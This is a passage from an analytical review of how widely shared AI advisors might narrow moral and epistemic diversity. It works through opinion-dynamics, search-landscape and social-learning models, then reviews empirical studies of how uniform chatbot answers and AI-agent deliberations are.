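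Past progress does not reassure them either. People today naturally think history has moved towards better values, because they judge it by values they inherited from it. Some of the agreement also came from pressure. Britain pushed many countries to give up slavery, so those countries did not come to agree by comparing both systems and choosing the better one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that advice from very capable AI would not necessarily make people's views converge, because people may choose advisors who share their outlook, as politicians do now. This differs from a future in which everybody consults the same few systems. But if independent reflection would lead people to different conclusions, agreement among the users of a shared advisor would be a reason to suspect the advisor's influence.

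Their standard is very demanding, though, because they ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value that the future could hold, and they think small moral differences could prevent this. The concern about shared advisors requires only that some practices are better than others. For example, a society can be right to abolish slavery without knowing what the best possible future would be.

### Moral truth and the ability to correct mistakes

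The claim that shared advisors could lead a society to settle on the wrong moral view needs a standard of wrongness that does not depend on what the society currently thinks. Moral facts would provide one, and so would principles that everyone affected could accept. The function Kitcher assigns to morality might too, if people could agree on how to measure it. Someone who rejects all such standards has to reject this form of the worry.

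A more modest claim is that shared advisors could make a society worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. This claim doesn't assume that there are moral truths, only that people sometimes regret a practice by their own standards and can compare it with alternatives. If nearly every family follows the same advice about a dying parent, those who regret it will find few families who chose differently and can tell them how it turned out. A subjectivist can regard that as a loss, and so can Leibo and colleagues, since even communities that never agree with one another need to find out when their own rules are failing.

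Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes a way to recognize moral learning without assuming that today's views are right, which is to judge a moral change by the process that produced it. If the change came from experiments in living, or from a procedure that reduced bias, people have some reason to regard it as progress. By the same test, they have more reason to regard a change that follows AI advice as progress if people tried the alternatives and those who fared badly could object, and less if everyone simply heard the same recommendation.

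The modest claim is limited because it depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that groups who suffered discrimination won much of their progress by protesting and organizing, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can do neither. A society might answer complaints very well and still never correct a wrong whose victims cannot complain. Anyone who thinks such a society could still be making a terrible mistake needs a standard beyond its members' own regrets.

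## Models that put an AI advisor into the network

A shared advisor resembles the royal family in Bala and Goyal's model. Everyone watches the royals, so their bad luck can lead the whole population to the worse option. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (2012) includes a version of this example in which the public ignore their own information once they see what the royals choose first. The chance of a mistake then depends only on the royals, so the size of the public does not change it.

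But royals try the options themselves, whereas a chatbot mostly repackages what others have found, so it can't mislead people through bad luck in its own trials. The royals in these examples also pay little attention to their subjects. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, lists this lack of reciprocity as one cause of failure. But developers train chatbots on what the public writes, so opinions travel from people to the AI and back.

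Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI "Oracle" to a model in which people average the opinions close to their own and may also be attracted to the truth. The Oracle reports the average opinion and has no other access to the truth. The simulations had 500 people with starting opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the truth was 0.8. When the truth attracted nobody and everyone gave the Oracle some weight, even just 1 percent, they all ended up at about 0.5, which was the average of their starting opinions and so no closer to the truth.

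When the truth attracted everyone, they all reached it, but the Oracle sometimes delayed them because its average of still-wrong opinions held back people who were correcting their own. Rodrigo had expected the Oracle to speed them up. It was more useful when only some people had access to the truth. Under certain conditions, everyone reached the truth if everyone consulted the Oracle, because its average carried the informed people's views to others who would have ignored them as too extreme. Rodrigo ran only five simulations for each setting, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

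### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied the same loop mathematically. They started from DeGroot learning, in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to, and added an AI that averages everyone's opinions and reports the result. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, and no new evidence arrives later. After the first round, opinions change as follows:

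AI's next answer = ρ × AI's current answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current opinions

person's next opinion = (1 − β) × weighted average of the opinions she listens to + β × AI's current answer

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the AI updates. When ρ is low, the AI quickly adopts people's current opinions. The number β measures how much a person relies on the AI. The training weights in the first equation represent how much each group's opinions count in the AI's training data. A group may count for more than its share because it writes more online.

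Everyone in the model eventually agrees, and Acemoglu and colleagues ask how far the consensus lies from the efficient answer, which is the simple average of all the original evidence. The simple average is efficient because each person's evidence is equally reliable and the errors are independent.

Suppose a majority group makes up 75 percent of the population and a minority group 25 percent. The majority's evidence averages 1 and the minority's averages 0, so the efficient answer is 0.75. People are three times as likely to have a link with a member of their own group as with a member of the other (homophily of 3). A majority member then has nine links within her group for every one outside it, so she gives the majority's opinion a weight of 0.9. A minority member has the same number of links with each group, so she gives each group's opinion a weight of 0.5.

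Without an AI, the consensus is 5/6, or about 0.83. The majority's evidence counts for too much because majority members mostly hear one another, while minority members hear both sides equally. Now add an AI with ρ = 0.5, on which everyone relies with a weight of 0.2. For these numbers, the general solution reduces to a simple formula, where w is the majority's training weight:

consensus ≈ 0.833 + 0.37 × (w − 0.833)

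| Arrangement | Consensus | Distance from the efficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| AI whose training weights match population shares (w = 0.75) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| AI that gives the majority 95 percent of the weight (w = 0.95) | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The representative AI removes only 37 percent of the error, because people continue to influence one another and the AI learns from their distorted opinions. To reach 0.75 exactly, the developers would have to give the majority a weight of only about 0.61. An AI that gives the majority a weight of 0.95 increases the error. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this always happens when two groups rely equally on an AI and the majority's weight is above a threshold, which is 0.9 for groups of these sizes. Above that threshold, the error also grows as the groups become more segregated.

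When people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels, so it is not a safe remedy.

### Fast and slow updating

Developers do not know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on their AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that improve the consensus at every level of reliance and throughout a range of segregation levels. They found a range of such weights when the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but no such range when it updates faster.

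The proof assumes more segregation than the example above has. For groups of these sizes, homophily must stay above 6, and the range considered must extend beyond 60. Raising the homophily in the example from 3 to 30 shows why reliance matters. The training weights still match the population shares in every row.

| Reliance on the AI | Updating | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.89 |
| Both groups 0.2 | Fast (ρ = 0.5) | 0.79 |
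| Majority 0.05, minority 0.6 | Fast (ρ = 0.5) | 0.92 |
| Majority 0.05, minority 0.6 | Slow (ρ = 0.95) | 0.83 |

The same AI moves the consensus closer to 0.75 when both groups rely on it equally, but further away when mainly the minority relies on it. In the second case, minority members replace their own group's opinion with an answer that mostly reflects the majority's, while majority members give little weight to the minority's evidence. Slower updating helps because the AI's first answer, formed before people influence one another, is exactly 0.75, and an AI that updates slowly keeps more of that answer.

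That advantage depends on the assumption that all the evidence arrives at the start, so a slow AI has no new evidence to miss. In a society where people keep trying new practices and learning from the results, slow updating would also delay the spread of their findings.

### One advisor or several specialists

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared a single global AI with local ones. In this version, each of two groups has evidence about only one of two topics. Each local AI covers one topic, trains only on the group that has evidence about it, and influences that group more than the other. These local AIs always bring the consensus closer to the truth on both topics than it would be without AI. If a single AI with one set of training weights replaces them, the consensus is worse on at least one topic.

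The first example, with a few changes, illustrates this. The truth is now 1 on both topics, and people with no evidence about a topic start at 0. Each local AI has a weight of 0.3 in its own group and 0.1 in the other.

| Arrangement | Consensus on the majority's topic | Consensus on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| One AI, majority weight 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One AI, majority weight 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
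| Two local AIs | 0.91 | 0.43 |

A single AI can beat the local one on the minority's topic, but only by giving up much of the accuracy on the other topic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single AI, because the designers of the local AIs know which group to consult on each topic, while the single AI must use the same training weights for both topics. A chatbot that relied on nurses for questions about pain and on farmers for questions about soil would behave more like a set of local AIs, even if one company ran it. In the model, having the right people inform each answer matters more than the number of companies.

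People often disagree about whose evidence should count on moral questions, but the model treats this as settled. For example, relatives who have nursed a dying parent know things that others do not, while a religious authority may claim a different kind of knowledge. The model's efficient answer is also a poor standard where a whole society shares a bias, as most societies did about slavery in 1700.

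### An AI that recommends what to try next

The DeGroot model describes how people weigh information they already have. Nobody in it tries anything new, so it cannot represent a group that stops searching too early. Fazelpour and colleagues added an AI to a model of search called the NK landscape, where the value of each decision depends on other decisions.

Fazelpour and colleagues model communities of 100 agents who face 20 yes-or-no decisions. The AI can advise on ten of these, which they call computational. In their example of drug research, the computational decisions might include choosing a method for predicting how a chemical behaves, while the other ten might include deciding how to involve patients in a trial. In the main version of the model, each agent also has the skill to change ten of the 20 decisions on her own.

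In each round, an agent has a 10 percent chance of looking at her neighbours' solutions, and if the best of them beats hers, she copies it. If she doesn't look, she either tries one change of her own or asks the AI. In the first version, the AI gives everyone the same advice, which is to copy the ten computational decisions of whoever is doing best in the whole community. The agent follows this advice only if it raises her score, but asking uses up her round either way.

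Fazelpour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared communities that had the AI with otherwise identical ones that did not. They measured transient diversity by counting the decisions on which each pair of agents differed, averaging over all pairs, and summing over the whole run. Uniform advice reduced transient diversity by 25 percent on average.

Whether the loss of diversity did harm depended mainly on how separable the problem was. In a fully separable problem, the best choices for the computational decisions do not depend on the other ten decisions. When at least 80 percent of the dependencies were within the same half of the problem, low or moderate use of the AI improved the community's final average score. At 70 percent or less, the AI made little difference at best and did harm when agents used it often. Diversity fell most in the separable problems, where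 scores improved, so some of the lost diversity was no longer useful.

When a problem is not separable, adopting only some of the leading hospital's decisions can lower another hospital's score, as the example with three decisions shows. Suppose the AI can advise on the night nurse and on family training but not on home care. The leading hospital does all three and scores 8, so the AI recommends a night nurse and family training to every hospital. A hospital that does none of the three scores 6. If it hired the nurse and trained the families but kept patients on the wards, its score would fall to 5. It therefore rejects the advice and has wasted a round in which it could have tried something else.

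This waste is one of two ways uniform advice reduces diversity. The other is that many agents adopt the leader's decisions at once and stop looking elsewhere, as they do in Lazer and Friedman's complete network. So in this model, a shared advisor acts like dense sharing when it tells everyone to copy the leader.

The AI brought early gains both to less skilled communities, whose agents could change five decisions on their own, and to more skilled ones, whose agents could change fifteen. The less skilled communities kept a small advantage to the end, but the more skilled ones often finished lower than they would have without the AI. Early results alone would therefore have made the AI look helpful to both.

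### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two ways to preserve variety. A randomized AI picks a random agent from the top 10 percent of the community and recommends that agent's computational decisions. A personalized AI recommends the one computational change that would most improve the asker's whole solution.

| Advice | Separable problems | Problems with strong links between the halves | Transient diversity |
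|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps with low or moderate use | Little benefit, harmful with heavy use | Falls in all settings |
| Randomized | Helps even with heavy use | Little benefit, harmful with heavy use | Falls in all settings |
| Personalized | Helps, but slightly less than randomized advice if the halves are fully separate | Helps substantially | Holds steady or rises slightly with light use |

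Randomized advice spreads people over several good solutions, so the community is less likely to settle on the first leader's solution. But the advice still isn't matched to the recipient, so advice from a random successful hospital can suit a particular hospital as poorly as advice from the best one.

Personalized advice solves both problems. Each person gets advice that suits her situation, so she wastes fewer rounds, and people in different situations get different advice, so they keep searching in different places. If a hospital sends patients home without further support, the advisor would tell it to hire a night nurse, which raises its score from 3 to 5. If a hospital has a night nurse but keeps its patients on the wards, the advisor would tell it to do without the nurse, which raises its score from 5 to 6.

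To check that fit was the reason, Fazelpour and colleagues tried another AI. Like the uniform AI, it copies all ten computational decisions from one member of the community, but it picks the member whose decisions would work best for the asker. Its advice worked much better than the uniform AI's.

Personalized advice can still lead to a dead end. The second hospital is now stuck at 6 because no single change will take it to 8. Recommending only one change at a time probably also explains part of the weaker results in fully separable problems. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also gained more when members focused their own experiments on the decisions the AI could not handle.

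All these agents see at once, and without error, whether a piece of advice would improve their situation, so bad advice only wastes a round. People asking moral questions lack this ability. The personalized AI also knows each asker's situation completely and predicts the results of a change perfectly. When Fazelpour and colleagues made it err some of the time, it did slightly worse, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. They do not endorse personalization in general, because their agents have no beliefs that an AI could confirm, and real personalization may reinforce people's biases or polarize them. Advice that suits an agent on a landscape raises its score, but advice that suits a person on a moral question may only suit her prejudices, and without a visible score she could have trouble telling the difference.

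### Whether moral questions are separable

The benefits of uniform advice depend on separating what the AI handles from everything else. Fazelpour and colleagues note that people already dispute whether this is possible when institutions use AI for high-stakes decisions, because the technical part may depend on human and social factors.

Some parts of moral questions seem separable. How well a drug relieves pain does not depend on a family's religion, so millions of families can hear the same answer without losing anything useful. Inconsistencies such as Condorcet's are similar, because whether two principles contradict each other does not depend on a person's circumstances.

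A recommendation about what to do is much less separable. Whether a parent should die at home may depend on a promise made years ago, on which daughter would have to give up her job, and on whether a nurse will come at night. Likewise, the same law on assisted dying may have very different results in a country with good palliative care and in one with hardly any. An AI that recommends the most admired country's law to everyone would resemble the uniform AI on the problems where the uniform AI did worst.

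Applying a moral principle can show a society that the principle is wrong, as Anderson argues, so the principle and its application are not separate. This counts against an answer that people who believe in universal moral principles might give. They might say that the right principle holds everywhere and only its application varies, so an AI could safely teach the principle and leave its application to people who know the circumstances. The model includes no way to measure how separable a real moral question is, so its thresholds of 70 and 80 percent give no practical guidance.

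### Cheap answers and too little investigation

In these landscape simulations, each agent divides her time between asking and exploring at a fixed rate. If people can choose how to divide their time, an easy source of answers may lead them to investigate less. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a version of this problem in 1988. In his model, people can investigate a changing world for themselves or copy someone else, which takes less effort but may leave them with outdated answers. Copying spreads as long as copiers do better than investigators. As it spreads, fewer people discover what has changed, and copying becomes less reliable. Eventually, copiers and investigators do equally well, and the population is no better off than if nobody could copy. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

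*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to a simulated population of 1,000 people. The AI learns from the whole population, and people can learn from it without penalty. In each round, the best behaviour has a 1 percent chance of changing, and a person who investigates has about a 63 percent chance of finding it. Collective understanding, roughly the share of people who know what currently works, settled at 0.58 both with and without the AI. Making the penalty for learning from the AI even lower relative to the penalty for learning from people did not change this result.

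Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Withholding the AI whenever investigation would be more reliable made people depend on it much less but did not improve collective understanding. Understanding improved when people asked the AI, checked its answer, and investigated for themselves if the answer was wrong. If the AI is wrong 42 percent of the time and a person's own investigation fails 37 percent of the time, this approach succeeds about 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.42 × 0.37). The remedy assumes that people can recognize a wrong answer. A family could notice that a pain drug does not work, but it has no similar test for advice that a parent's suffering is worth a few more weeks of life.

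Updating the AI too rarely did harm in these simulations, especially when the world changed fast. This doesn't contradict the threshold that Acemoglu and colleagues found, because the two models describe different dangers. An AI that updates quickly repeats people's opinions back to them before they have taken in other evidence, while one that updates slowly gives outdated advice. A society that is still trying out new practices faces both dangers.

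In other versions, the AI could also investigate the world directly. This helped a great deal when its investigations took few resources and usually succeeded. When they often failed, collective understanding fell unless people checked the AI's answers. For now, an AI can test computer code by running it, but it has no comparable way to find out what it is like to live under a moral rule.

Relying on the AI may also weaken people's own ability to investigate. Collins and colleagues modeled this by reducing a person's chance of investigating successfully by a tenth each time she learned from the AI, which leaves her with less than half her original chance after seven times. Collective understanding then fell, even among people who checked the AI's answers. It stayed high if people could also learn from one another, even with a larger penalty for doing so, because over time they turned to human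 teachers, who did not weaken their ability. This result depends on human teachers still being available.

People may find it hard to choose well between sources. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, report that guiding simulated people in choosing how to learn resolves a variant of Rogers' paradox. In their experiment with real people, participants chose poorly between assistants on their own and did better with guidance.

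### Users who explore only for themselves

Someone who wants an AI's help with a letter may try two ways of asking and keep the better result. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) finds mathematically that such small experiments do not add up to enough exploration for everybody, even if users share their experiences.

In their model, a series of users choose between two options of unknown quality. Each user makes a fixed number of choices, sees the complete record of everyone before her, and cares only about her own results. She may therefore try the less promising option early on if what she learns could improve her later choices. It makes little difference whether she values her total result, her best one or her worst one.

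For any fixed number of choices per user, there is some chance that users try the better option a limited number of times and then never return to it. The average loss per user therefore does not shrink towards zero as the number of users grows. Suppose the better option has failed several times by chance. The next user expects to lose more by trying it than she could gain in her few remaining choices, so she avoids it. The user after her sees the same record and avoids it for the same reason. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that somebody other than the users has to drive the exploration.

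The users in these models all start with the same beliefs and see the same record, so they never disagree. In Zollman's simulations, agents who started with different beliefs kept both options in use for a while without anyone exploring on purpose. A platform that gives everyone the same record and the same interpretation of it removes this source of trials and has to replace it with another.

### Several models instead of one

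Disagreement between AI systems is one possible replacement for human disagreement. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI systems built or trained differently might not all get stuck on the same assumption. They also expect groups of AI systems to avoid much of the social friction that diversity causes among human researchers.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related idea with actual language models. They were concerned about knowledge collapse, in which AI systems train on one another's output until only a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas is left. They divided a fixed collection of encyclopedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The models then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided again as training data. They repeated this for ten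 rounds and measured after each round how well the models predicted genuine text.

The single model was best only in the first few rounds, when it benefited from having all the data. Over ten rounds, four models did best. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had little data to learn from, but it improved over time. In a test of 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. Larger models collapsed faster when there were only one or two of them. Having several models still helped when Hodel and West mixed in 10 percent genuine text in every round.

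Here too, an early lead turns into a later loss, but the result does not show that having several AI companies would preserve moral disagreement. The models in the experiment were thousands of times smaller than current chatbots, and the test measured how well they predicted encyclopedia text. Most importantly, Hodel and West gave each model different data, so companies that train on similar data may get little of this benefit. *The Deliberative Deficit* also found that mixing model families added only a little variety to the answers.

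Variety within a field can also fall while new combinations across fields become more common. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first effect the AI Prism. Language models favour the most probable answer, further training narrows the range again, and users accept the result because it saves effort. In Ghafouri's account, a person accepts the AI's answer when

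(chance that the AI is right − chance that she is right) × benefit of being right > cost of asking − cost of working it out

She may accept the AI's answer even if she thinks her own would be better. Suppose that being right is worth 10 to her and that, on the same scale, asking takes 1 unit of effort and thinking takes 5. She expects to be right 80 percent of the time and the AI to be right 60 percent of the time. The left side is −2 and the right side is −4, so she asks. Her choice is reasonable for her, but when many people make it, everyone has fewer independent answers to draw on.

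The second effect arises because an AI can translate one field's specialized language into terms that people in another understand. In Ghafouri's example, a city planner asks an AI to explain fungal networks as if they were a transit system, and gets ideas for making a city more resilient. Moral traditions have specialized languages too. A secular nurse who asks what a Buddhist family means by a good death might find a practice worth trying on her own ward, much as Derex and Boyd's students benefited from visiting another pair.

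Ghafouri expects the second effect only where people question, select and rework what the AI gives them. The theory represents new combinations as the product of ease of translation, the effort the AI saves, and the user's judgment, so users who contribute no judgment produce no new combinations, however good the translation. The theory consists of words and simple formulas, without a simulation or an experiment, so it does not establish which effect is larger. Ghafouri also treats variety as good in itself, whereas in the landscape models it helps only while people are still searching. If everyone who asks about another tradition gets the same summary of it, they may all borrow the same idea.

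## How alike AI answers are on moral and political questions

In the landscape simulations, an AI that gave everyone the same advice made a community less varied, while one that tailored its advice to each person did not. How closely real chatbots resemble the first AI depends on whether one compares their wording, arguments or verdicts. For example, two answers about assisted dying can use the same arguments in different words, or reach the same verdict by different arguments.

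### Ways of measuring variety

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a model | Many answers from one model to the same prompt | Whether another company's model would answer differently |
| Similarity across models | Answers from different models to the same prompt | Whether people's answers would vary any more |
| Distinct claims | The statements about the world that the answers contain | Whether different claims lead to the same recommendation |
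| Distance between survey positions | Ratings and rankings on a fixed questionnaire | Views and reasons that the questionnaire leaves out |

For the first two measures, researchers usually convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard score for the similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

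Counting distinct claims requires some allowance for how often each claim comes up. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use a formula that ecologists developed to compare the variety of species in different places:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of the answers' content that a claim takes up, and the sum runs over all distinct claims. If a chatbot makes four claims about hospice care equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim takes up 85 percent and the other three take up 5 percent each, its diversity is about 1.8, less than if it made only two claims equally often.

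New wording can easily be mistaken for new content. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They repeated this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where each conversation had begun. Reddit discussions between people on matched topics varied more in meaning.

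Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen ways of restoring variety. Raising one model's randomness setting from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but the average distance in meaning from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations less alike because the model produced different nonsense in each one, so anyone looking only at similarity scores would have judged the training a success.

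Correct answers can also leave out most of the alternatives. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6 percent of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, and they named Einstein most often. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others.

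Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the variety users get by default from what they can get by asking for several answers or for alternatives. Asking brings out more variety, but still much less than exists. Cheng and colleagues found that most people who ask what to believe want a verdict, so the default matters most for shared advisors. Measuring variety this way requires a list of valid answers. People who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about which answers belong on that list, whereas mathematicians can agree on what counts as a proof.

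### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues studied how often models repeat themselves and how similar their answers are to those of other models. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If models from rival companies are that similar, people gain little by consulting a second chatbot.

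Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The answers concentrated on one image, a river, which appeared in 80.5 percent of them. A weaver appeared in only 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images came up a few times each. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tested.

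Their more important objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity score of about 0.11. But any two answers to one question share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers to the same question that expressed different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level *Artificial Hivemind* treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected responses from people, who might also answer alike.

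The long tail affects what users and developers can do. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased the measured variety, presumably because the models could already produce the alternatives. Kong and colleagues did not get this result with prompts, but they studied long conversations with no outside input, whereas a person who consults a chatbot keeps bringing in new material.

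Rare answers could also help a society keep exploring. If 95 families in 100 hear one recommendation about a dying parent and five hear another, a few may still try the second. But how often chatbots produce rare metaphors is a poor guide to how often they give rare answers to moral questions, because an unusual metaphor for time carries no risk.

### Twenty-seven systems and a web search

Wright and colleagues studied the claims that chatbots make about the world. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, using the same 200 prompts for each of 155 topics. The topics included marriage, racism, genocide and nuclear weapons, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). Software split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. For comparison, the researchers analysed the top 40 Google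 results for each topic.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, which counts against the view that AI answers are steadily becoming more uniform. But every model was less varied than the web search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports a score of 2,621 for the best chatbot and 3,110 for Google. The University of Copenhagen says the best model was GPT-5 and that it was at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google. By those scores, GPT-5 was about 16 percent less varied; the 18.7 percent figure is how much more varied Google was than GPT-5. The true gap is larger, because a search can find more than the 40 pages contained.

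Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Models that could draw on web pages made a wider range than those that relied on training alone, but the benefit was uneven because sources in many languages are scarce. On topics specific to a country, the models' answers were often closer to English Wikipedia than to Wikipedia in the local language. People who ask about their own country's history may therefore get the version that English speakers tell.

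The scores pool the answers to 200 prompts, so they describe what a whole population of users would hear, which is what matters for a shared advisor. But they don't show what people would otherwise have read. Few people open 40 search results, and if everyone reads only the first, a web search may give a population less variety than a chatbot does. The study also counted claims rather than recommendations, and a chatbot could tell two families different facts about hospice care and still recommend it to both.

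### Verdicts on policies and dilemmas

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested recommendations directly. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of each trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and presented the policy either as new or as already in force.

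One dilemma concerns a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, at a loss of 1 percent of the emissions savings. When a politician's staffer asks whether to introduce this pause, the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

Across six chatbots, about 70 percent of the answers backed a policy when it already existed, but about 34 percent backed it when it was new. The two figures would have been equal if the answers had depended only on the trade-off. Differences between the chatbots explained just 6.2 percent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, so asking several chatbots would not have protected the staffer from this bias.

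Some preference for existing policies is sensible, since any change has drawbacks and people may have planned around the current rules. The researchers also found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes and home heating.

This bias towards existing practice could preserve variety or reduce it. Suppose one hospital sends dying patients home and another does not. The chatbot would advise each to carry on, so both practices would survive and people could compare them. This resembles inertia, one of the mechanisms that Smaldino and colleagues list for keeping solutions varied. But if no hospital sends dying patients home yet, the chatbot would discourage all of them from trying it. In the bandit models, a group that stops trying the new option learns nothing more about it. The bias is therefore most harmful when nearly everyone follows one practice and a better one is new.

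In tests on moral dilemmas, language models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. They did so whether or not the action would break a moral rule. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes another study that found similar caution in AI proposals for dealing with climate change.

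The models in the moral study also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the verdict. Two families with the same dilemma might get opposite advice because one asked whether to continue treatment and the other asked whether to stop it. This variety is unrelated to what suits either family, so it is closer to the randomized advice in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations than to the personalized advice.

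Models from different countries can also make similar choices. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. Claude, from the United States, and DeepSeek, from China, were the most similar pair, and their budgets for Spain had a correlation of 0.99. A model's country of origin did not reliably predict its preferences.

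Two budgets can be highly correlated and still differ. If one model divides 100 euros among four programmes as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and another as 31, 27, 23 and 19, the correlation is exactly 1, but the first gives the top programme four times as much as the bottom one, while the second gives it less than twice as much. The models differed mainly in how evenly they spread the money.

In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), every model argued for either side when asked to, including on 50 questions of public policy. When users asked for help with a real decision, the models followed the users' stated preferences less, to a degree that varied by model, while the influence of the models' own positions stayed about the same. A user can therefore get a chatbot to argue for an unpopular view, but has to ask, and people who want advice may not think to.

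### When language models deliberate

Some researchers propose using groups of language models to represent missing perspectives in public debates or to simulate citizens' discussions. *The Deliberative Deficit*, which found that AI groups start with about a third of the variety of human ones, also followed what happened when they talked. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents answered questions from one of twelve real citizens' assemblies. They rated statements about the issue and ranked possible policies, and in two thirds of the runs they held a discussion and then answered again. The distance between two members is:

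distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their answers)

| Group | Average distance at the start | Change after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People in citizens' assemblies | 18.8 | −1.2 |
| AI agents told simply to deliberate | 6.6 | +0.4 |
| AI agents given detailed norms for deliberation | 6.5 | +0.3 |

In groups that mixed models from different companies, which started at about 9.5, the distance did not shrink either.

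The AI agents rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged one another's basic assumptions. They mostly elaborated on different parts of a view they already shared. Even so, their discussions scored almost as high as people's on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, averaging 2.94 out of 4 compared with 2.98.

The agents in a group all had the same instructions, which might explain why they were so similar. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports a pilot of 60 discussions that tested this by giving each agent a persona based on the answers of real assembly members. The personas raised the starting distance from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the agents still did not deliberate as people do. In the human assemblies, discussion brought people's policy preferences together more than their opinions on the underlying considerations. The agents with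 personas came to agree more on the considerations, but no more on the policies.

AI agents can also become more alike without hearing from anyone else. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of conversation. They gave 25 agents roles such as nurse or shop owner and starting opinions spread evenly across both sides of an issue. The agents then discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the general direction of politics for ten rounds. In a control condition, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. Another model rated each reply from strongly against to strongly for, and the researchers calculated the variance of the ratings.

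| Whose earlier replies each agent saw | Average loss of variance |
|---|---|
| Only its own | 44% |
| Its own and those of about six others in a small-world network | 70% |
| Its own and those of six or seven others, mostly in its own half of the group | 82% |
| Everyone's | 86% |

The average variance started at 0.573 and fell to 0.324 for isolated agents and 0.075 for fully connected ones. Conversation therefore accounts for about half of the fall in the fully connected groups. Some of the other half may come from the instructions, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, and nearly all of the isolated agents' drop in variance came between the first and second rounds.

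In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended up on the same side, so the half due to conversation was not a move towards compromise. Because the starting opinions balanced, averaging them would have brought the groups close to neutral. The groups instead became more extreme on average, while isolated agents became more moderate.

Fadel and colleagues tried three sets of instructions meant to preserve variety, such as telling agents that the number of people who hold a view is no reason to accept it. The instructions mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems.

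### Why studies disagree about networks

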